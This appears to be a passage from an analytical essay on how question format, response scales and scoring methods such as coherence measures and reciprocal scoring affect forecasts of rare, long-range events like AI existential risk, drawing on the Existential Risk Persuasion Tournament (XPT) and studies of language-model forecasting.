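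Forecasters who habitually give low probabilities also score well on rare events. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024), the simplest way of prompting a language model beat more elaborate ones, apparently because the model tended to give low probabilities and most of the events didn't happen. When the researchers reworded the events as their opposites, the model gave low probabilities to those too. A survey format that pushed answers towards zero could look accurate for the same reason.

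A single surprising outcome can make a distorted forecast score better than an undistorted one. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Scored as single yes/no forecasts, these get Brier scores of 0.955 and 0.835. If a separate question had inflated the superforecasters' answer to 11.8%, as the linear model predicts with a λ of 0.2, their score would have improved to 0.777.

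### What a long wait changes

The coherence theorem applies to forecasts for 2100 as well as to forecasts for next month. Any advantage that a constant-sum question has only because its answers are coherent should therefore persist for distant events, and repaired threshold answers should share it.

Advantages that depend on how people think are less certain to last. Fox and Clemen found less partition dependence among people who knew more about the topic, and everyone knows less about 2100 than about next year, so λ may grow with distance. Suppose an expert believes an outcome has a 30% chance. If λ is 0.2, the expert answers 34% to a separate question and 28% when the outcome is one of five bins. If λ is 0.4, the answers are 38% and 26%, so the gap between the formats doubles from 6 points to 12. No experiment seems to have measured λ at different time horizons, so this argument is only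 a reason to expect format effects to persist. The 20-year gap between threshold and quantile questions in the AI Impacts survey is another reason, though it concerns a related pair of formats rather than this one.

It is less clear whether the format that is more accurate on short-range questions would also be more accurate for rare and distant events. *Is it so much to ask*, an essay on forecasts of existential risk, cites a literature review in which Luke Muehlhauser found no good data on long-range forecasters and no way to know whether short-range skill carries over. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), a paper on superforecasting, acknowledges that it is unclear how much the methods that train good forecasters can improve judgments of rare, high-impact events.

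*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers three ways a forecaster might justify such a probability to a sceptic (induction, deduction and subjective estimation) and argues that none of them supports using the published figures in public policy. Induction needs a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and Mellers and colleagues point out that unique risks have none. On this view, the choice of question format hardly matters here, since a better format would only give a tidier record of poorly supported opinions. But *False Dichotomy Alert* replies to a related argument that nobody can justify extreme precautions against a rare disaster without at least a tacit judgment of how likely it is. People who have to make that judgment still have reason to care whether the question format has made the estimate ten times higher.

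### Short-term questions as a stand-in

Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet, but researchers can score the same people on questions that resolve sooner. The XPT had 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that accuracy on those 38 was almost uncorrelated with every long-term risk forecast it examined. The most accurate quarter of participants held no consistent view about extinction.

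Short-term accuracy may still be relevant despite that result. With only 38 questions, luck accounts for much of anyone's score, and the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Questions that resolve in 2030 will make it possible to compare short-run and medium-run accuracy.

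The follow-up can't compare formats, because the tournament didn't randomly assign people to constant-sum or threshold questions. A new experiment could randomly assign formats for short-term AI questions, which would give good evidence about questions of that kind. To extend the result to 2100, a researcher would have to assume that the format's distortions stay the same for smaller probabilities and more distant dates. The XPT data neither support nor refute that assumption.

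Short-term questions provide a more direct link when they are chosen because their answers should change long-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds the most. From 2022 to 2023, the institute also developed a method of generating questions, called "conditional trees", and tried it out on the risk of extinction from AI.

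This approach depends on small probabilities too. Suppose a sceptic whose forecast is 0.12% thinks that some warning sign has a 10% chance of appearing by 2030, and would raise the forecast to 1% if it did. To be consistent, the sceptic's forecast without the warning sign must be (0.12 − 0.1 × 1) / 0.9, or about 0.02%. A survey that accepts only whole percentages would record this as 0, and probably the original forecast as well. The choice between bins and thresholds can make a difference only if the response scale is fine enough to record such small probabilities.

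### Coherence as a stand-in

Analysts can check coherence without waiting for outcomes. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) measures incoherence as the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set. The choice of distance matters a great deal for rare events. One expert's answers might fall from 45% to 40% when they should not fall, and another's might fall tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%. By squared distance, the first error is about 31 times as large as the second (0.00125 against 0.00004). By Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the measures the paper justifies, the second is about 1.7 times as large as the first (0.0043 against 0.0026). Squared distance would therefore make almost any question format look coherent in the tail.

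Showing every outcome together seems to improve coherence, at least for a language model. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found that asking GPT-OSS-120B about a full panel of events in a single query eliminated most of the incoherence in its answers. A constant-sum question similarly shows people the full set, but the experiment had no human respondents.

Answers can be coherent and still share an error. *Probability Contracts* (2026), which also tests language models, compares their answers with exact correct probabilities and measures their shared error separately from their disagreement. This distinction matters for people too. Under the linear model, someone with a belief of 2% and a λ of 0.2 answers 11.6% when asked whether the event will happen and 88.4% when asked whether it won't. The two answers add up to exactly 100%, but the first is almost six times the person's belief.

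### Scoring forecasters against each other

In 2021, Karger and colleagues proposed another way to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. In reciprocal scoring, forecasters are rewarded for accurately predicting another group's forecasts. If each group expects the other to try hard to find the right answer, its best strategy is to do the same. The XPT used this method for its long-run questions.

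*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes two tests of scoring people on how well they predict others' forecasts. In a randomised trial, some respondents learned that they would earn the most by accurately predicting the forecasts of a separate team of superforecasters. They spent as much time and consulted as many sources as respondents scored on actual outcomes. In the second test, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's forecasts of how policy measures would affect deaths from COVID-19. The review calls the results very promising but notes that skilled forecasters may be better at colluding.

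The trial shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people, which would be useful when comparing formats without outcomes to score. But reciprocal scoring can't show which format is more accurate, because it rewards any bias that a respondent shares with the reference group. Suppose everyone believes that an event has a 2% chance, and the reference group answers separate questions and gives a median of 11.6%. A respondent who also answers a separate question and says 11.6% gets a perfect score. A respondent who sees five bins and says 5.6% is much closer to 2%, but gets a penalty of (0.056 − 0.116)² = 0.0036. If the reference group had used the five bins, the two respondents would have swapped scores.
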